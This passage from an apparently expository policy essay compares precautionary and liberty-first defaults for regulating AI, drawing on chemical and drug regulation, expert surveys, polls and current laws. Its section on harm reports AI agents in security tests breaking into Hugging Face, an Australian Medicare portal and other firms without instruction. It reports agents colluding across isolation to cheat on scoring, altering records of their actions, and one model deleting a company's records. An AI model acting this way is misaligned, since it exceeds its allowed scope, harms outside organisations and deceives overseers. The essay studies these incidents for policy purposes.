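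The contrast between fewer than 200 chemicals and more than 20,000 is strong evidence that companies produce more data when they can't sell without it, but weaker evidence that people are safer. European authorities have found many registrations incomplete, and some of the data already existed. The contrast also doesn't show that regulators need a veto. A similar rule for AI would require the hypothetical developer to submit its test results before release. The developer could still release the model on the planned date, because its file would be complete even though its results were inconclusive.

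Both systems also had to deal with products that were already in use. Under REACH, regulators could take a chemical off the market years after people started using it, because factories can stop making it. A new AI law could not withdraw models whose weights are already public.

### Counting false alarms

Critics of precaution often list scares that came to nothing. In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that a supposed risk was not real, according to The Nature Institute. They concluded that only four were clear cases of needless regulation. One was the American campaign against swine flu in 1976, when the government vaccinated over 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The vaccine appears to have caused a paralyzing illness in a few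 hundred of them.

The other 84 cases were not all real dangers, so four out of 88 is not an error rate of 5 percent. The evidence was still disputed in some of the 84, and the government had never regulated in others. The disputed cases matter most here because their outcome depends on the default, and some may yet prove to be false alarms.

Hansen and Tickner's method misses some cases because they started from examples that critics had already published, and critics notice famous products. Nobody complains about a drug that a company abandoned because approval would have cost too much. A restriction can also keep people from discovering that it was unnecessary, since researchers have less reason to study a product that can't be sold. The chapter is a good answer to critics who exaggerate how often precaution fails, but a regulator can't use it to estimate how many false alarms a precautionary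 default would produce.

The European Environment Agency's project has the opposite problem with missed harms. Its first volume, in 2001, started from a selection of known hazards and examined whether governments could have acted sooner. Early warnings look convincing once people know that a substance is deadly, but an official at the time would also have seen warnings about substances that turned out to be harmless. The agency also does not claim to be neutral. The opening summary of *More or less precaution?*, a chapter of its 2013 report, attributes part of the opposition to precaution to "vested interests".

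### Light rules and the American internet

Supporters of the liberty-first default often point to the internet. American companies dominate online search, social media and cloud computing in much of the world, and they grew without needing a license for each new service. In *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), the law professor Anupam Chander argued that American law was a major reason for their success. A 1996 statute known as Section 230 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and American privacy rules were lighter than European ones. Companies in Europe and parts of Asia faced more legal risk for similar services.

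These rules plausibly helped. A video site that had to check every upload in advance, or pay for every libel, might never have started. But the United States also had government-funded networks, leading universities, plentiful venture capital and a huge market that mostly shared one language. Europe gave websites some protection from liability in 2000 and still produced few very large internet companies. China requires licenses for commercial internet services and censors them heavily, yet it has some of the world's largest internet companies. It also keeps out many of their foreign rivals, so its example doesn't show that licensing is harmless.

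Section 230 also complicates the comparison, because Thierer and Dickinson want courts to deal with harm after it happens, and this law keeps many such cases out of court. If the law explains America's success, the lesson may be that companies grow faster when they don't have to pay for certain harms, which is a less appealing argument to the third parties who suffer them.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) draws a different lesson from the internet, whose designers built it for a small community of trusted users and gave little attention to security. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the computers on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. Courts convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and they became much harder to fix as businesses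 built on the same design. This is a reason to settle safety requirements early. But it isn't clear that a licensing agency in the 1970s would have chosen better ones, since a government agency was paying for the design.

### What California's report took from history

In a report requested by California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues studied tobacco and fossil fuels in detail, as well as the internet. In both industries, companies had evidence of harm that the public lacked. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was dangerous, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product." In the energy industry, a 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute warned of melting ice caps and rising seas, but in 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the risk.

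These cases are relevant to a rule that depends on inconclusive evidence. Under a liberty-first default, a company gains whenever the evidence stays unclear, so it has reason to hide results or pay for confusing ones. A precautionary default rewards clear evidence of safety, as Sachs argued, but it may tempt the company to hide bad results from the regulator. Bommasani and colleagues favor transparency and independent checks of companies' claims, but they do not recommend a license. They say they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

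The report also describes regulations that succeeded. Builders follow codes that specify details as small as the height of a stair, and they still build houses. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required seat belts in new cars from 1968, over the industry's opposition. Pesticide makers must get approval, but the rules allow conditional registrations and emergency exemptions so that farmers don't lose their crops.

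Bommasani and colleagues chose moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. That is a sensible way to learn how governments miss opportunities, but all three of their main cases are about governments that did too little, unlike the critics' cases of governments that did too much. Engineers also knew how people died in car crashes before lawmakers required seat belts, while nobody has seen the kind of attack the hypothetical developer's testers were looking for.

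### Where drug approval fits AI badly

Carpenter and Ezell describe what makes the FDA's system work. Each drug the agency regulates is a particular molecule, so it can combine the experiences of thousands of patients who took it. The agency knows which companies are developing drugs and can see their trials. Doctors and insurers make it hard to sell an unapproved drug widely. Researchers know where to look for most harms. Liver damage, for example, has standard measurements, and trials are often large enough to show how common it is.

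An AI model is harder to define. Customers can train it further or connect it to other software, and either can change its capabilities. The regulator would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, and tests of the original might no longer apply. Companies that build products on someone else's model may not have the information to test it properly.

A model can also be dangerous before anyone sells it. A drug that fails in trials and stays unsold endangers almost nobody, but thieves who copied an unreleased model could use it at once. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for large training runs or data centers as well as for release.

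Some consider the lack of good tests perhaps the biggest obstacle to licensing AI. Some AI harms have no known probability, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about the goal of a drug trial or the airworthiness of a plane. Aircraft designers work to a standard of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI. If legislators created a license today, officials would have to invent much of the standard for granting it.

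Enforcement is difficult even for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had promised 85 further studies, and five years later they had completed 26. American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI developers face far less oversight than banks do.

### Where it could work

Some features of the AI industry would help a regulator. Training the most capable models takes huge data centers, so the companies that supply the computing power could report a large training run even if the developer didn't. A small number of big developers would be easier to supervise than thousands of small ones, and they can afford to keep the necessary records. This advantage would shrink if many more organizations could afford to train such models.

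Carpenter and Ezell also explain why drug companies try to stay on good terms with the FDA. They earn the most from their newest drugs, so they will soon need another approval. AI developers replace their models much faster than drug companies replace their drugs, so they would have at least as much reason to keep the regulator's trust.

The history of drug regulation also gives some reason to doubt that strict countries must lower their standards to compete. European countries used to require weaker evidence than the United States, but they moved toward the American standard, and many observers now think Europe is stricter. However, a drug company has to satisfy regulators in each country where it wants to sell, whereas people in a strict country can download an AI model published elsewhere.

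Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval system for AI. The FDA's system, and the statistics and trial methods it relies on, took most of a century to develop. Governments could start with registration and incident reports, learn which tests predict harm, and add a veto later. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues more confidently that an AI agency could be more flexible than older licensing agencies. It also argues that developers should make a case for safety before development starts, although there would be no model to test at that point.

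Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a serious weakness in gradual learning, which is that a catastrophe might happen first and leave conditions that are hard to escape. American drug law became stricter after the sulfanilamide deaths and again after thalidomide. Aviation did somewhat better. *Frontier AI Auditing* recounts that industry leaders supported compulsory certification in 1926 because they believed airplanes could not reach their full commercial potential without federal safety standards. But the government raised those standards sharply only after accidents such as the Grand Canyon crash of 1956. Society was still able to improve its rules after each of these disasters.

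### Separating the default from everything else

None of these histories isolates the effect of the default. The 1962 drug law changed the standard of proof, the time limit and the control of trials all at once, just after a scandal that would have changed companies' behavior anyway. REACH came three decades after the American chemicals law and relied on a different agency, different courts and better science.

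Governments tend to choose strict rules for technologies that already look dangerous. Nuclear power plants need licenses, for example, while most phone apps don't. If licensed technologies turned out to cause more deaths than unlicensed ones, that wouldn't show that licensing caused the deaths, just as high death rates in hospitals don't show that hospitals make people ill.

A country's drug rules also affect people in other countries. American officials learned of thalidomide's dangers from birth defects in Europe, and European patients take drugs that companies tested to satisfy the FDA. Each place therefore gets some of the benefits and drawbacks of the other's rules, which makes the difference between the two defaults look smaller than it would be if the whole world chose one of them.

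A compute threshold for AI licensing could allow a better comparison. Researchers could study developers just above and just below it, before and after the law took effect, and estimate how much licensing delayed releases or increased testing. The estimate would be rough because there are so few developers. Researchers could not use the same method to learn whether licensing prevents catastrophes. Suppose the chance of a mass-casualty attack using AI is 2 percent a year without licensing and 1 percent with it. The chance of going 20 years without an attack would then be 67 percent without licensing and 82 percent with it, so 20 years without an attack would be very weak evidence about which rule was better.

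## What is known about harm from AI so far

AI agents broke into the computer systems of several companies and a government in 2026. Nobody has publicly linked AI to a mass-casualty attack, the danger the hypothetical developer's testers were looking for. The evidence of harm is therefore much clearer for cyberattacks than for mass-casualty attacks. It also helps to distinguish between harm that has happened, what models can do in tests, and forecasts.

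| Risk | Harm that has happened | Shown in tests | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Break-ins at companies and a government website, with stolen data and cleanup costs | Agents can get into real systems without human help | An attack that cuts off power, banking or hospitals for millions of people |
| Biological weapons | No publicly known attack that AI made possible | AI greatly helps beginners with biology problems on a computer, but a laboratory trial found no clear benefit | An AI-assisted attack that kills thousands or millions |
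| Loss of control | Agents went beyond their instructions and harmed outsiders, but people could still shut them down | Agents that were supposed to be isolated worked together and altered records of what they did | A system that nobody can stop or correct |

### Who the break-ins affected

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use to log in to each other. The company found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets. Its staff worked around the clock to rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials. It also hired outside investigators and advised users to replace their own access tokens. It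 gave no figure for the cost, and in mid-July it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data.

When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff switched to a model with published weights and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. This small false alarm supports Howard's argument that restricting access to AI can hurt defenders.

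In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the agent accessed no personal information and that the government has since published the data the agent took. Officials closed the portal, which many researchers used, and moved the data to more secure systems.

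The delay in telling the government may have mattered more than the data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the break-in to June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12 but did not email the responsible agency until September 10, and then used an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email the next day. For the 83 days before that email, Australia didn't know about the weakness and so couldn't fix it, and anyone else who found it could have used it. The government's inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, concluded that the immediate damage mattered less than what the case revealed about how poorly prepared the country was.

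After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organizations. One lost credentials and exposed several hundred rows of live data. Another was a security company that automatically installed a malicious software package one of the models had published. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In the third case, the model got into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the company was real. Neither of the two organizations Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything.

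In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other parties' systems. It also reported that the model in the first case had deleted some of the company's records. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had separately reported that Claude took unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges this.

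Google confirmed on September 18 that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. It said it had contacted the affected companies but did not say what damage the break-ins had caused. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) mentions a similar breach involving a Meta model.

### What the victims had in common

None of these organizations had agreed to take part in a test. Most of the reported harm is modest and consists of lost staff time, lost services and exposed data. Nobody is known to have died. OpenAI itself was spending more than $500,000 a day to review data about its agents' attacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026). This expense gives a developer a reason to be more careful, but it doesn't compensate the victims.

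The victims also depended on the developers to find out what had happened. Hugging Face detected its own intruder, but Australia and at least two of the organizations that Claude attacked did not. A victim can't repair an injury it doesn't know about, or sue over it, as California has done over the Hugging Face break-in. The external cost therefore exceeds the initial damage, because the weakness stays open until somebody explains it.

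These cases show that careless testing can harm outsiders before a model goes on sale. They are much weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

The number of known cases depends on how thoroughly developers search. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs but left out some that also had internet access, so it missed the fourth case. A wider search of about 481 million records found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but Claude closely reviewed only the 9.2 million records that an automated filter selected.

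The cases are also connected, because Irregular, a contractor that builds cybersecurity tests, ran the tests behind all four of Anthropic's cases and all three of Google's. Its spokesperson told Axios that the same security issues had led to incidents at other labs. One contractor's mistake can produce many break-ins, so counting each break-in as independent would make the evidence about AI in general look stronger than it is.

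In most of these tests, the developers had told the models to hack something and had switched off the safeguards used in released models. Anthropic thinks the same behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. That reassurance applies less to the Medicare case because the agent's task was research, although it too lacked the usual safeguards.

Small accidents are weak evidence about the risk of very large ones. If one break-in in 100 led to a catastrophe, the chance of ten break-ins without a catastrophe would be about 90 percent. If one in 100,000 did, the chance would be 99.99 percent. Ten break-ins without a catastrophe are therefore likely under both assumptions, even though the danger is a thousand times greater under the first.

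### People who use AI to do harm

Criminals and governments also use AI for attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had stopped what it called the first documented large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). It said a group backed by the Chinese state had tried to break into about thirty organizations and succeeded in a few. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers other operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

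It is hard to tell how much of this harm AI added. Skilled hackers broke into companies long before they had AI, and some of these attackers would have gone ahead without it. Defenders also use AI, as Hugging Face did. An accident like the one at Hugging Face is easier to attribute to AI, because no person wanted the attack and it would not have happened without the agents.

The evidence about biological weapons is thinner and mixed. AI gave beginners no clear advantage in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, but helped them a great deal with Zhang and colleagues' computer tasks. Attempts that a company blocks are also inconclusive. Someone who asks a chatbot about a pathogen may be a student, a fantasist or a capable terrorist, and the company can't publish much of the evidence that would help outsiders tell which, because the details could help future attackers.

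Safeguards can also fail without anyone being hurt. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the danger may have been slight. But a regulator who relied on a safety case that included the filters would have been wrong about those chats for eleven months. License applicants should have to show both that their safeguards work when tested and that they are running.

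### Whether people are losing control

"Loss of control" can mean that an agent temporarily ignores a limit or that a system permanently escapes human authority. The first kind has happened. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff to OpenAI with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents mainly seemed to be seeking information about how the test was scored so that they could cheat. In their written reasoning, they recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

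This is worrying because hundreds of agents took part in an attack that no person had asked for. It is still far from the second meaning, because the agents were trying to score well on a test that people had given them, and most of the attack ended when their runs did.

Such behavior is hard to interpret even with a complete record of it, as Anthropic's cases show. In July the company considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence and changed its mind. It now thinks the models tended to explain away signs that the targets were real and pursued their task recklessly. When Anthropic reran the case of the model that had stopped by itself, that model usually kept attacking. Anthropic found no attempt by the models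 to hide anything and no goals beyond the assigned task.

The company also admitted that its checks before release had not led it to expect misbehavior this serious. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave in real ones.

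In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue something other than what people intend. The Next Web reports that the rating went from "very low" to "low".

The reason a model is rated low-risk matters as much to the choice of default as the rating itself, because it determines how long the rating will hold. If a model is safe because it lacks some ability, each more capable model needs a new assessment, whereas the next model would start with some evidence in its favor if developers had learned to make models reliably do what people intend. A low rating based on limited abilities can therefore support releasing the models it covers, but it gives little support to a lasting presumption that such models are safe.

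Outside checks on such ratings are new. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument about the risk of catastrophe from models that automate research and development, and found it inadequately supported. Four companies took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the danger from AI agents that they use internally. The companies chose to participate and can withhold information from the public. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and could publish only what the company did not redact, although they reported that it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

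### What experts expect

Because there are no past AI catastrophes to study, regulators often turn to surveys of experts. The most detailed recent one is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

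The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, each rating only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as before, then assuming that both would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

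| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The average was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks without new precautions, and above 5 percent for all 24 with them. Saeri and colleagues note that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks.

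These numbers are very high, partly because of how the study defines catastrophe. At the earlier figure of $10 million per death, a million deaths would cost a hundred times the financial limit. Widespread fraud or a week of serious computer failures could exceed the financial limit without killing anyone. The study also groups biological weapons with hacking under "weapons and cyberattacks", so it gives no separate figure for the attack that the hypothetical developer's testers were looking for.

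Averages can also hide disagreement. An average of 21 percent could mean that everyone said 21, or that 85 experts in 100 said 9 percent and the other 15 said 90. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts differed most over how likely the worst outcomes were. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer. Of the 826 experts the researchers invited through channels where they could track replies, 163 completed the survey.

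The study has a clearer result about who bears the risk. The experts rated the general public and AI users as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with it to governments and the developers of general-purpose models, and little to the public. This supports regulation of some kind, but Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work. One expert might have taken "practical precautions" to mean licensing, and another might have taken it to mean better testing.

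An older and larger survey, "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI", covered people who build AI rather than people who study its risks. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. Some were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5 percent. Others were asked only about such outcomes resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10 percent. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the difference shows how much the wording affects these answers.

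In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary political and economic events. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates hardly converged.

The figures from 0.38 to 10 percent come from different questions, dates and samples, so they aren't a range of estimates for one event. Even the lowest would be hard to accept as the risk from a single release. But no respondent in these surveys estimated how much danger one more model would add, which is what a regulator has to decide.

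### How good the forecasts have been

Superforecasters have a poor record on AI, despite their good record on other subjects. Participants in the 2022 tournament also forecast when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters gave it about a 2 percent chance by 2025, and AI experts about 9 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated how well models would soon do on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, though the experts came closer.

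These forecasts were about what AI would be able to do, not the harm it would cause. A person can underestimate how soon models will solve hard mathematics and still be right that the models won't cause a pandemic.

The forecasting record weakens the argument, made for example in the Law & Liberty essay, for postponing rules against existential threats until those threats are closer. If even specialists underestimate the pace of AI progress, lawmakers who plan to act just in time will probably act late. The record also weakens low estimates of the risk of catastrophe, to the extent that they assumed slow progress, but it doesn't show that the high estimates are correct.

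### What polls can and cannot show

Polls suggest that most people favor testing and caution. In a 2025 survey of 3,128 American adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Only 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules. On testing, 72 percent thought independent experts should do it.

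The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people in Britain and reported in 2025 that 88 percent thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk. That power is more like blocking a dangerous model than requiring a license.

The Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 Americans about superhuman AI in the autumn of 2025. Sixty-four percent thought that nobody should ever build it, or that nobody should until developers had proved it safe and controllable. About 5 percent supported fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, and few respondents can have had a settled view about what would count as proof. But Gallup got a similar result with a question that also mentioned a cost of caution.

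Poll answers don't amount to consent. A person who tells a pollster that experts should test AI hasn't agreed to any particular danger that remains after the tests. Respondents don't see the test report, and their answers aren't binding on anyone. A poll, like a vote, can't waive the rights of people who disagree or who live elsewhere. A patient who wants a model released tomorrow could fairly make the same objection to a poll that favors delay.

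Polls are better at refuting a claim of public consent than at establishing consent. About nine people in ten decline to endorse rapid AI development when polled, which makes it hard to believe that the public has accepted the risks by using AI products, as a developer might argue.

### Whether to wait for better evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review that about 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they act on weak evidence, their measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the danger may arrive before they are ready, perhaps too quickly for them to respond.

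The seventeen researchers whom Casper and colleagues criticize are among the best-known defenders of a high bar for evidence. Their 2024 essay, "A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy", urges lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with the internet and other tools. Without that comparison, a government could concentrate on attacks that AI makes no easier and neglect those it does make easier. The essay's first author, Rishi Bommasani, later helped lead California's report.

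Arvind Narayanan, who also signed that essay, and Sayash Kapoor make a more specific objection in "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy" (2024). A forecaster can estimate a probability from similar past events, a well-tested theory or personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are no past events similar to human extinction by AI and no well-tested theory of it, so forecasters have only their judgment, and nobody can check whether a person is good at judging events this rare. They conclude that if a government restricts people's freedom based on such an estimate, it can't properly justify the restriction to those who don't share the judgment.

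This is a strong objection to using a survey to set a threshold, and the inconsistent answers to Grace and colleagues' questions support it. It is weaker as a defense of the liberty-first default. A regulator who ignores an unreliable estimate of 5 percent still has no reliable evidence that the risk is zero, and people exposed to the risk could also ask for a justification that doesn't depend on someone else's optimism. The objection is also weaker against claims about cyberattacks, because similar events have now happened.

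Casper and colleagues argue that requiring strong evidence of harm before regulating AI favors action on the risks that are easiest to document. Companies decide what to study and disclose, and researchers find familiar, easily measured harms sooner than new or diffuse ones. A high bar for evidence also rewards companies for not looking for harm. Casper and colleagues would not postpone transparency measures such as duties to register models, let outsiders examine them, and report incidents.

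In the Medicare case, an AI agent broke into a government system in June 2026. An Australian legislator who looked for evidence of such a break-in the following month would have found none, because the proof was in OpenAI's records. According to PM&C, AI developers can see the most of their models' behavior and emerging risks. As long as that is so, the absence of public evidence partly reflects what developers have found and chosen to share.

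The incidents also give the other side some support. Several of the break-ins happened because someone had mistakenly left test computers connected to the internet, and Irregular says it has fixed the known problems on its side. If a legislature had responded in August by requiring a license for every public release, it would not have addressed the problem that had just occurred.

The two camps disagree less about gathering evidence than their titles suggest, since the seventeen researchers also want more transparency and systems that give early warning of harm. They disagree mainly about government restrictions imposed before the evidence is in, so it matters what kind of evidence would be enough. Requiring a successful attack with a biological weapon would mean waiting until people have died, but if a repeatable laboratory result is enough, a trial much larger than the one by Hong and colleagues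 could provide it without harming anyone. People who support a license, and people who oppose one for lack of evidence, could say in advance which result of such a trial would change their minds.

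## What AI laws and bills do when evidence is unclear

Most laws on powerful AI models let a developer release a model while people still disagree about its dangers. China is the main exception, because a company there must complete a government filing before offering a chatbot to the public. Most of the American bills of 2026 would let officials stop a model, but only after the officials show that it is dangerous.

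The table compares the laws that governments have already adopted.

| Law | Who acts first | Who must show what | If evidence is unclear or officials are silent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer publishes a safety framework and a report on each new model | State must show that the developer broke a duty | Release goes ahead | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | Release goes ahead | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
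| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Release goes ahead | Passed in 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Developer notifies the European Commission | Developer must show that a very large model deserves an exemption; Commission must show grounds for restricting it | Extra duties apply, but release goes ahead | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| China's generative AI measures | Developer tests its service and files with the regulator | Developer must show that the service meets the standard | Public launch has to wait | In force since August 2023 |

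### From licensing to disclosure

American lawmakers first considered licensing. In May 2023, Altman proposed to the Senate an agency that would license AI above a certain level of ability and could revoke the license. Two months later, in "Frontier AI Regulation", Markus Anderljung and colleagues from AI companies, universities and think tanks called for safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to enforce the standards, with licensing as one option.

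Neither proposal specified how strong the evidence of safety had to be, so it was unclear what would happen to the hypothetical model after three weeks of inconclusive tests. Congress adopted neither. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", The Washington Post reported.

California came closer to a precautionary rule in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. But the developer itself would have judged whether the risk was unreasonable. If the attorney general disagreed, the state would have had to prove its case in court. The hypothetical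 developer could have released its model on schedule, but might later have had to defend three weeks of inconclusive testing as reasonable care.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill selected models by size and cost when smaller, specialized ones might be as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading. He asked experts for advice, which led to Bommasani and colleagues' report on tobacco, fossil fuels and the internet.

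SB 53 replaced the ban on unreasonably risky releases with a transparency rule. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. The text reproduced by Counsel Stack defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Finding such a risk does not make a release illegal, so the hypothetical developer could publish its inconclusive results and release the model on the same day.

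The duty to follow a published framework lets each developer choose its own default. If a developer has promised to hold back any model that its testers cannot clear, releasing the hypothetical model would break the law. A rival that has promised to hold back only models its testers find dangerous could release the same model legally. This gives companies some reason not to promise much, although the cautious developer can loosen its promise later as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change.

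New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it in 2025, also barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law.

### Europe's presumption and China's filing

The European Union's AI Act puts the burden of proof on developers when it is unclear whether a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, security or society. The law presumes that a model is capable enough if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. Unless the argument succeeds, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

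This resembles the presumption that Sachs defends, but it determines only which duties apply. The developer doesn't need permission to release the model. The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict or recall a model. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

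The voluntary code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 is more cautious than the law. Signatories decide in advance how much systemic risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their tests, and go ahead only if the remaining risk is within the limit. A developer that took the margin seriously would have trouble releasing the hypothetical model, since weak tests call for a wide margin, but developers propose both the limit and the margin themselves.

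China's measures cover services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes public chatbots. Before launch, the company must assess the service's security and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officially this is only a filing, but it works much like a license because the company can't open the service to the public until the regulator accepts it. The company therefore has to wait if the tests leave the regulator unsure or the regulator takes months to answer.

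China also has an explicit standard of proof, which the American licensing proposals lacked. Under a technical standard from 2024, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample must be acceptable. Most of the risks concern content, such as challenges to the political system, discrimination or false information. A 90 percent pass rate may be good enough for offensive answers, but it would be far too low for questions about pathogens, since a model that gave useful help with one dangerous request in ten could help a patient attacker a great deal.

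The measures don't apply to models that a company uses only internally or doesn't offer to the public in China. The measures are good evidence that a government can make AI companies wait for permission, but weak evidence that waiting would prevent the kind of attack the hypothetical developer tested for.

### American proposals in 2026

The US federal government has relied on voluntary measures. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a review that developers can decline. In September, the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Dario Amodei notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the accord encourages companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, as his company, Anthropic, had begun to do. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to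 form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

In June, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act, which proposed binding rules. Large developers would have to publish safety reports before releasing new models, report accidents and undergo audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft would also have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, while the conservative Republican Chip Roy called overriding state laws a "non-starter".

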